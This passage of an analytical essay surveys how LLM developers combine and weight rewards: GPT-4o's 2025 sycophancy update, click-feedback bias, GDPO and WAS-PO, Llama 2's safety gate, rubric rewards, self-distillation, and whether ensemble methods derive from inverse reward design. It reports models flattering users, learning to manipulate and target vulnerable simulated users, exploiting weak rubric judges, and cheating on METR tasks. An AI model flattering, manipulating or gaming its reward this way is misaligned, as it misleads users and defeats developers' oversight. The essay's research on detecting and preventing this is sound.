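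A weighted sum is the correct Bayesian inference if each reward equals the true reward plus its own independent, normally distributed error, and each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that error. Developers usually choose weights by how much each goal matters, however, rather than by how reliable each reward is. The sum also discards any disagreement between the rewards. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1 and 1 gets the same total as one that scores 4 and −2, so training does not favor the answer on which the rewards agree.

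### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, partly because OpenAI added a new reward to an existing mixture. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes its chat models on example answers. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI says that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights.

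The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In his lecture, Lambert blames the clicks more directly than OpenAI does.

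Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.6 points, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. None of the offline evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Its user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so the trial shared a bias with the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers were concerned about the new tone and style, but none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI released the update despite their unease and later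 described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction may well be a better proxy, but a developer still has to decide how it relates to what people want.

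### What a model of users' ratings would need

In the Berkeley account, a thumbs-up is a choice that depends on the true reward, so a developer needs a model of that choice to learn from it. OpenAI doesn't describe such a model, and what it would have had to represent is a matter of analysis. At a minimum, it would need to allow for users approving of an answer because it agrees with them. For users who click at all, a simple version is

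$$P(\text{thumbs-up})=\sigma(h+\delta f)$$

where $h$ is how much the answer really helps, $f$ is how flattering it is, and $\delta$ is the effect of flattery on ratings. Suppose an honest answer has $h=1$ and $f=0$, a flattering one has $h=0$ and $f=1$, and $\delta$ is 2. Users then give the honest answer a thumbs-up 73% of the time and the flattering one 88% of the time. A reward model that leaves out $\delta$ will conclude that the flattering answer helps more, and additional clicks will only make it more certain.

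Clicks alone can't correct this, because they measure only the sum $h+\delta f$. If the developer starts with a standard deviation of 1 for both $h$ and $\delta$, unlimited clicks on the flattering answer still leave a standard deviation of 0.71 for its helpfulness. A cautious planner could act on that remaining uncertainty. Expert judgements of helpfulness would reduce it, and comparing them with the clicks would show how large $\delta$ is. The model could then treat the disagreement between experts and users as bias in the clicks, whereas a weighted sum would only average the two.

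A fuller model would also account for the many users who never click and those who rate advice before finding out whether it works. It would have to let $\delta$ vary from user to user. It would also have to treat the effect of flattery as an error common to many clicks, because counting each click as independent evidence would make the posterior far too narrow.

Berkeley researchers had already studied this last problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved normally with everyone else. A trial that averages over users could easily miss such behaviour. The later GPT-4o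 update affected real users, but OpenAI describes a general shift towards flattery and does not report that the model targeted particular users.

### Rewards that overlap

Even when every reward is accurate, the weights may not do what a developer expects. GRPO adds the weighted rewards and then compares the totals within a group of answers. A 2026 variant called GDPO puts each reward on a common scale before adding them:

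$$\hat A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Suppose four answers are equally accurate and their length rewards are 0.61, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.76. Dividing by their standard deviation, 0.065, turns a weight of 0.3 on length into 4.6 per point of length reward before the final rescaling. Small differences in length then determine which answers the policy learns from.

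Correlation between rewards also changes the effect of their weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) splits the scaled rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards, summing the scaled rewards with weights $w$ is the same as summing the components with weights $\Sigma^{1/2}w$. In one experiment, accuracy had a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5, and the average correlation between them was about 0.65. The effective weights were 1.11 and 0.81, so format counted 73% as much as accuracy instead of half as much.

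Whether adding correlated rewards matches the developer's intention depends on what she means by the weights. If a weight of 0.5 is the value of one point of format reward, the correlation needs no correction, and adding the rewards before scaling them, as GRPO does, matches her intention. If she means that format should count half as much as accuracy after allowing for their overlap, the ordinary sum gives format too much influence. Olaleye and colleagues adopt the second reading. Their method, WAS-PO, removes the overlap by multiplying the scaled rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ before adding them.

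The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to write instructions for software tools. The table compares the weighted reward during training with accuracy on new problems. The maximum reward is different in each row.

| Number of rewards | Training reward, GDPO | Training reward, WAS-PO | New problems, GDPO | New problems, WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 47.4% | 45.7% |
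| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 44.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 51.6% | 48.6% |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO earned more reward in every run but did no better on new problems. It also scales rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, and the researchers did not separate the effects of the two changes in these runs.

Removing the overlap between rewards can reverse one of them. With two rewards weighted $a>b$, WAS-PO gives the second a negative weight when their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment, the correlation was about 0.98 near the start, which turns those weights into 2.94 and −2.01. A correct answer in the wrong format then scored higher than a correct answer in the right format. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, while accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. GDPO ended with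 86% accuracy and nearly every correct answer in the right format. Olaleye and colleagues didn't test safety rewards, but they advise against using WAS-PO with a safety reward unless that reward's weight can't become negative.

A likelihood would handle overlap differently, because two rewards can agree by both being accurate. Suppose two reward models both measure the true reward, which has a variance of 1, and each adds an independent error with a variance of 0.25. Their correlation is 0.8, entirely because both measure the true reward. Averaging them would halve the error variance, but with weights of 1 and 0.5, WAS-PO would give the second reward model no weight. A Bayesian method would discount it only to the extent that the two models make the same errors, which their correlation doesn't measure.

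Some developers change the weights during training. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers, using four rewards for correctness, format, efficiency and the quality of its discussion. Every few steps, their method moves each weight towards

$$\tilde w_k=w_k\big(1+\alpha\,(t_k-\bar R_k)\big)$$

where $t_k$ is a target for reward $k$, $\bar R_k$ is its current average, and $\alpha$ is larger for rewards below their target. With $\alpha=1$, a target of 0.9 and an average of 0.5, the weight moves towards 1.4 times its current value. The judge learned the required format after about 50 steps, so training could then concentrate on correctness, and Qian and colleagues report better results than with fixed weights. But these weights follow progress and not reliability. A reward that stayed low because it was faulty would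 gain weight too.

### Gates

In a weighted sum, a very helpful answer can make up for being unsafe. A gate prevents this by letting one reward override another. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes training separate reward models for safety, $R_s$, and helpfulness, $R_h$, partly because the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward was

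$$R=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled this reward and subtracted the usual KL penalty. Suppose two answers to an untagged prompt both score 0.9 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.14 for safety and the other 0.16. Before rescaling, the first gets a reward of 0.14 and the second gets 0.9. An equally weighted average would give them 0.52 and 0.53.

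The gate depended on the accuracy of the safety model. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. The other 45% would have received their full helpfulness score on a prompt that Meta had not tagged.

Llama 2's gate somewhat resembles worst-case optimization because one low score can rule out an answer, but its two rewards measure different goals rather than estimate the same true reward. A fixed rule settles conflicts between them, regardless of the safety model's uncertainty. If the safety score is the probability that an answer is safe, a score of 0.5 means complete uncertainty, yet an answer with that score passes the gate on an untagged prompt.

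Gating one reward on another also correlates them. In Olaleye and colleagues' experiments, the format and length rewards counted only if the accuracy reward was above zero, and this rule was the main reason the rewards rose and fell together.

### Rubrics

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no single correct answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, $c_j=1$ or $0$, and the reward is

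$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one of each, and an answer names the right illness (essential), explains the symptoms (optional) and avoids a dangerous drug (pitfall), but doesn't advise seeing a doctor (important). It scores $2.2/2.9=0.76$. A verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

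Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which generally worked better than the fixed sum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge rated answers without a rubric and 31.7% when the judge compared them with a reference answer. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, and rubrics written by a language model that hadn't seen a reference answer gave 32.0%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, cites a study in which training on both verifiable and rubric rewards beat training on either alone.

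In Gunjal and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the results. Several of the same researchers later tested how much this matters in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

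Both judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required statement, or discussed the right topic without making the right claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges. Adding a second judge would therefore reveal some errors and miss others, as with ensembles of reward models.

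A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. The three strong judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on errors or content to avoid.

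Inverse reward design addresses this problem. A rubric's writer can list the facts that a good answer needs, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add. Standard rubric training applies no penalty to a statement the rubric doesn't cover, just as a literal robot applies no penalty to lava that Alice never mentioned. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration with only one random seed and did not test whether adding more penalties would prevent the decline.

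Researchers found a way to detect when training stops helping. They put the rubric in the prompt of the model being trained, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to give the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. Over each training run, its correlation with the strong judges' reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of the best one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising to the end, so it did not show when to stop.

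*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the Berkeley account. It treats a judge's score $J$ as

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

where $B$ is the combined effect of biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ instead of the true reward. This formula has a hidden true reward and a description of how the feedback departs from it. With a prior on the true reward and probabilities for $B$ and $\epsilon$, it would give a posterior. The prior would matter a great deal, because a single judge's scores can't show whether $B$ or the true reward has risen.

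*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random subset of its criteria at each training step. Dropping 30 to 50% worked best. A variant drops similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate doesn't keep rewarding the same behaviour. This further improved the score from a stronger judge on unfamiliar benchmarks. Each shortened rubric resembles a candidate reward, but the policy trains on them in turn and learns to do well on average, whereas worst-case optimization would score an answer by the shortened rubric on which it does worst.

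### Averaging policies

A developer who doesn't know how to weight two rewards can train a policy on each and decide later. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one instruction-following model, train a copy with weights $\theta_i$ on each reward $R_i$, and average the copies:

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Rewarded soups averages the weights of policies trained on different rewards. To offer eleven trade-offs between two rewards, a developer would normally need eleven training runs, but this method needs only two, one for each reward. WARM, a later method from the same lead author, averages the weights of reward models trained on the same comparisons.

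The researchers tested policy averaging, which takes less compute than training on mixed rewards, on LLaMA-7b, a small model even then. They used one reward for complete summaries and another for factual ones, and measured how far the whole range of trade-offs fell short of the ideal, so lower scores are better. On news articles, averaged policies scored 0.367, slightly worse than the 0.340 for policies trained on mixed rewards. On Reddit posts, averaged policies did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

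Rame and colleagues describe the user's reward as unknown during training, which is close to the assumption that the Berkeley work starts from. If that reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, and the averaged policies achieve the best possible trade-offs, then one of those policies is optimal for the user. The method allows for several possible rewards, much as Multitask Inverse Reward Design does by mixing behaviour. But it assigns them no probabilities, and someone still has to choose $\lambda$ by testing the averaged policies. The method probably also preserves any error that all the rewards share, such as a preference for flattery.

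### Comments and error messages

All these methods reduce feedback to numbers, which lose most of what a written comment contains. A failed unit test may return a reward of 0 together with a message that line 73 divided by zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, train on the message itself. After the model answers question $x$, it receives the feedback $f$ and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the same answer. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

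$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. In one of their examples, the question asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With the feedback in its prompt, the model finds the part of its code that included $n$ less likely and most of the rest about as likely as before. If the probability of a token falls from 90% to 10%, its advantage is −2.2. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage, so the correct parts would share the blame.

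On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many sampled answers. It can also use a successful answer to the same question as feedback on a failed one. On science and tool-use tasks without error messages, this gave 70.2% overall accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on a few individual tasks.

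*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback, a correct solution and a critique that follows the model's own reasoning step by step. Training with the critique led to accuracy 5.27 points higher than training with the solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A different correct solution uses other words and perhaps another approach, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proposes a related method, in which the model writes a second answer after reading the feedback and learns to give that answer the first time.

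These methods can learn from almost any feedback that fits in a prompt, which is the generality that reward-rational choice was meant to provide. Researchers don't have to specify which options a person had or how reliably she chose among them, because the model's interpretation of her comment replaces the likelihood. However, *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that standard self-distillation doesn't train the model to interpret feedback, so what it can learn depends on how well it already understands the comments.

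The model also doesn't explicitly represent doubt about the person who wrote the comment. If a user complains that an answer should have agreed with him, the model may assign a higher probability to a more agreeable answer and learn to give it. If two users leave opposite comments, the model may spread probability over both kinds of answer or follow whichever comment comes last. Even if the probability is spread, the training step copies the new probabilities into the policy and keeps no separate record that the feedback conflicted.

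## What developers' published methods adopted

Researchers have mostly tested ensembles and uncertainty penalties on small models. *RewardUQ* lists six papers that penalize uncertain rewards while training a policy. Developers' accounts of training their released models contain much less about uncertainty. The closest published practice is Google's use of averaged reward models, but averaging discards the disagreement between models that a penalty would be based on. For mathematics and programming, several developers now avoid learned rewards where they can.

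Closed developers publish little about their rewards, so a company could be using an ensemble of reward models in every training run without outsiders knowing. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they don't use one. OpenAI, for example, named the goals behind its mixture of rewards only after the GPT-4o update had gone wrong, and it still didn't give the weights.

### Learned rewards in open reports

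Meta's Llama 2 report (July 2023) describes a KL penalty and two reward models, but the reward models measured different goals. Google came closer to an ensemble with the open models introduced in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025), which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to a Korean-language summary, *(논문 요약) Gemma 3 Technical Report (Paper)*, Google combined distillation from a larger model with reinforcement learning. The rewards came from human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems, and Google used weight-averaged reward models, as in WARM.

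Hahami and colleagues write that weight averaging "trades the distributional signal for robustness". Developers probably accept this trade because an averaged reward model takes little compute to run.

WARM relies on shared pretraining, whereas Gleave and Irving thought their negative result cast doubt on the practice of building one large pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so other researchers can build ensembles whose members have different pretraining. However, the largest of these models has only 3 billion parameters.

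Other open reports from 2025 describe several sources of reward but no ensemble or uncertainty penalty. Alibaba's report on Qwen3, from May, lists three: rules that a program can check, a language model that compares answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, from July, combines verifiable rewards with a critic, which is the model judging its own answers against rubrics. Moonshot keeps updating the critic on tasks with verifiable answers so that evidence from these tasks also improves its judgement of open-ended ones. This is a limited form of learning across feedback types, but the critic still outputs a single judgement with no measure of uncertainty.

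The KL penalty is more common in these reports, though no longer universal. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 includes it in the training objective. Moonshot penalizes Kimi K2 for moving away from a recent version of itself, which limits each update more than the total change over training. The Allen Institute for AI removed the penalty when it trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, and said that this allowed less restricted updates without leading to overoptimization or unstable training.

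### Avoiding the reward model

In the reasoning training of R1-Zero, the first version of R1, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers, programs that passed their tests, and the required format. DeepSeek said it didn't use a neural reward model because such a model may be vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the process.

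DeepSeek did use reward models later, to make R1 helpful and harmless on general requests. In a longer, September 2025 version of the paper, it says that it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more training on them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore guarded against reward hacking through early stopping, at a point it chose itself. Gao and colleagues had found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in their experiments.

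JetBrains gives a slightly different reason in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Every prompt in the reinforcement learning data for its Mellum 2 model has a correctness check that a program can run, so JetBrains didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". DeepSeek was worried about a policy that exploits a reward model's errors, but noise can do damage even without exploitation.

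JetBrains used a modified form of GRPO. In standard GRPO, a policy can learn as much from a meaningless difference in scores as from the difference between right and wrong. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers, and a reward model scores eight of them 0.70 and the other eight 0.71. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the answers get advantages of −1 and +1. Eight right and eight wrong answers, scored 1 and 0 by a check, would get the same advantages. If all 16 answers are right, the check gives them equal scores and the policy learns nothing from them, as it should.

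JetBrains achieved this reliability by restricting the training data to tasks that a program can check. In a sense, the developers applied the Berkeley idea of caution themselves by deciding where they could trust a reward and training only there, whereas the cautious robot in Lavaland had to work that out for itself. The restriction doesn't help with requests that a program can't check, including most requests for advice.

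### A test has no variance

Verifiable rewards change what uncertainty about a reward can mean. An ensemble measures how much several fitted reward models differ, but a unit test involves no fitting. Five copies of the same test return identical results on any given program, so their minimum and mean equal the single score, and a penalty on their variance subtracts nothing.

The test is still a proxy, because a program that has memorized the three lists in a sorting test scores 1, the same as one that sorts. In June 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The result was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

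A developer could create disagreement by asking five programmers to write separate tests from the same description. If each chose different lists, a program that memorized the first programmer's lists would score 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The variance would be 0.16 and the worst case 0, so both cautious rules would work again. But if all five programmers forgot the empty list, a program that crashes on an empty list would pass every test. An ensemble of reward models has the same problem when hurried annotators make the same errors.

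Inverse reward design could help here, because it would treat "sort any list" and "return these three results" as separate possibilities for what the programmer wanted. A prior based on the task description would strongly favour the first. None of the methods in the reports described here uses such an inference. Developers can still repair a faulty test by hand, but only after someone notices the fault.

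### Learned graders for proofs

A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, but it can't check an ordinary written proof this way. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, therefore brings back a learned reward. A grading model scores each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The policy also has to assess its own proof, and its reward, provided the format is right, is

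$$R=\alpha R_{\text{proof}}+\beta R_{\text{self}},\qquad \alpha=0.76,\ \beta=0.24$$

where $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the self-assessment is sound and agrees with the grader. Suppose the grader gives a flawed proof 0. If the policy claims that the proof is correct, it earns nothing, but if it correctly identifies the flaw, it earns 0.24. The policy therefore has a reason to be honest about its own mistakes. But this is uncertainty about an answer, and the grader's score is still treated as the truth.

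DeepSeek's method for labelling new training data for the grader is closer to the Berkeley ideas. The grading model grades each proof many times, and further checks test whether the faults it reports are real. If the checks confirm enough of the gradings with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to human experts.

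Suppose six of eight gradings give a proof 1, the other two give it 0, and the rule requires two confirmed faults. If the checks confirm both zeros, the proof is labeled 0, although its average grade is 0.75. This procedure resembles worst-case optimization with a safeguard against a single mistaken grader, combined with asking people about unclear cases. It suits proofs because one real error invalidates them. But all the gradings come from one model, so an error the model never notices won't produce a low score. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek also replaced the human experts entirely with the automatic part of the procedure.

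NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (September 2026) largely follows DeepSeek's reward design in training a Nemotron model on 9,597 proof problems, with 16 attempts per problem in each batch. But it sets $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which removes the reward for self-assessment, so the policy gets no reward for a flawed proof whether it admits the flaws or defends the proof. NVIDIA reports that the training reward rose quickly, as did performance on separate problems judged by GPT-5.5. Using a second judge can reveal whether the policy is exploiting the first judge's errors, provided the two judges don't share those errors.

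### Whom the ensemble papers credit

Five of the main papers on ensembles and penalties do not cite *Inverse Reward Design*: those by Gleave and Irving, Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues, and Hahami and colleagues, and *RewardUQ*. All five cite another 2017 paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues' work on learning from human comparisons. If developers had taken these ideas from Berkeley, one would expect some trace of *Inverse Reward Design* in the research on reward uncertainty that came between it and the developers' methods.

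Coste and colleagues are specific about where their rules came from. For the mean and the minimum, they cite two optimization textbooks, from 2004 and 2006. For the variance penalty, they cite a 2019 paper on imitation learning by Kianté Brantley and colleagues, and two papers on offline reinforcement learning, from 2020 and 2021. In offline reinforcement learning, a program has to learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything out. It may build several models of how the world responds to its actions, and a plan that relies on one model's mistake can look much better than it is. The 2020 method, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, therefore plans with

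$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures the uncertainty about what will happen after action $a$ in state $s$. This has the same form as the penalty on disagreement between reward models. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor, was one of Yu's co-authors, but the doubt in this formula is about the consequences of an action and not about what people want.

Hahami and colleagues explain that the idea changes for language models because the only remaining uncertainty is about the reward. When a chatbot writes a word, the new state is always the old text plus that word. They also connect their formula to offline reinforcement learning and thank Brantley for guidance early in the project. Both the citations and the personal connections document a link from these fields to the ensemble rules.

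Four of the five papers do cite work by researchers close to CHAI, for other purposes:

- Coste and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 paper in an appendix, as a study of reward hacking.
- Gleave and Irving cite a 2017 paper on choosing comparisons that Dragan co-wrote. They group it with methods that are "difficult to scale" and that researchers had demonstrated only in low-dimensional environments.
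- *RewardUQ* cites Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell among methods that estimate a mean and a variance.
- Eisenstein and colleagues cite Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's work on pessimism, which is the firmest link between Russell's collaborators and RLHF.

Zhu and colleagues calculate a set of plausible rewards from the comparisons and optimize for the worst of them. Eisenstein and colleagues object that this pessimism accounts for uncertainty due to the limited number of comparisons, but not for uncertainty in the features that the reward model learned in pretraining. Their experiments suggested that pretraining mattered a great deal. At least some researchers at Google therefore knew about a Berkeley form of caution and thought it left out an important source of error.

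A missing citation is only weak evidence against influence. Gleave had co-written *Active Inverse Reward Design* four years before his paper with Irving, so he certainly knew about inverse reward design. Yet when the later paper proposes risk-averse training as an alternative to the KL penalty, it cites work on risk in reinforcement learning and nothing on inverse reward design. Researchers tend to cite the method they are using, and an earlier project may have shaped their choice of problem without appearing in the references. The sources that Coste and colleagues name for each rule are stronger evidence against influence, because they explain the rules without any contribution from CHAI.

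### Where the people went

Researchers' career moves are stronger evidence of influence, mainly at Google. Shah joined DeepMind after his doctorate at Berkeley. Dragan later became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind while remaining a Berkeley professor. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, and Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT. Abbeel was affiliated with both Berkeley and OpenAI in 2017, which shows early contact between the two but not which ideas they exchanged.

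*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on its safety research, has Shah as its first author and Dragan as its last. It proposes that an AI judge should ask for guidance when unsure, which is close to the Berkeley idea of asking for feedback. Its warning about estimating uncertainty in large language models may help explain why such methods have been slow to reach practice. But the paper sets out a research approach and doesn't document the rewards used to train Google's released models.

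More detailed records link Gleave's internship at DeepMind to the Gemma models. Eisenstein and colleagues, who tested Gleave and Irving's hypothesis about shared pretraining, thank Dragan for discussions. They also thank Olivier Bachem, Geoffrey Cideron, Robert Dadashi, Johan Ferret and Léonard Hussenot, among others, for building the infrastructure for their experiments. These five wrote WARM with two others. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists all five except Cideron as members of the Gemma team.

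These connections make it likely that the Google researchers who developed weight averaging knew about the work on ensembles, but that does not mean WARM derives from inverse reward design. Eisenstein and colleagues took a hypothesis about pretraining from Gleave and Irving, and it would apply equally to ensembles used for something other than human preferences. WARM also has a nearer ancestor in rewarded soups, a 2023 method for averaging policies whose development Ramé led.

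### Inheritance or separate invention

A cautious robot in Lavaland resembles a policy trained on the lowest of several reward models' scores. The resemblance alone doesn't show whether the ensemble researchers inherited the idea from Berkeley or got it elsewhere, because planning for the worst case is older than both methods. If they had inherited it, their methods would probably also share features that are specific to inverse reward design and absent from optimization textbooks.

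None of the five papers contains anything like the most distinctive feature of the Berkeley work, its model of how a designer chooses her reward. In the five papers, uncertainty about the reward comes from differences between training runs or from a distribution fitted to the comparisons.

Developers also had practical reasons for the other safeguards. Gleave and Irving recall that earlier researchers added the KL penalty to language model training because policies had learned to produce gibberish that scored well. DeepSeek and JetBrains avoided reward models because of reward hacking, cost and noise. An engineer would encounter these problems in training without having read about uncertain objectives, and several groups could easily have arrived at similar solutions.

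Separate invention therefore better explains the ensemble rules, which drew on robust optimization and offline reinforcement learning, and probably weight averaging too. Inheritance explains some of the language model research that members of the original Berkeley group did themselves, such as distributional preference learning and the $\chi^2$ penalty. No developer appears to have published an account of using either method to train a released model.
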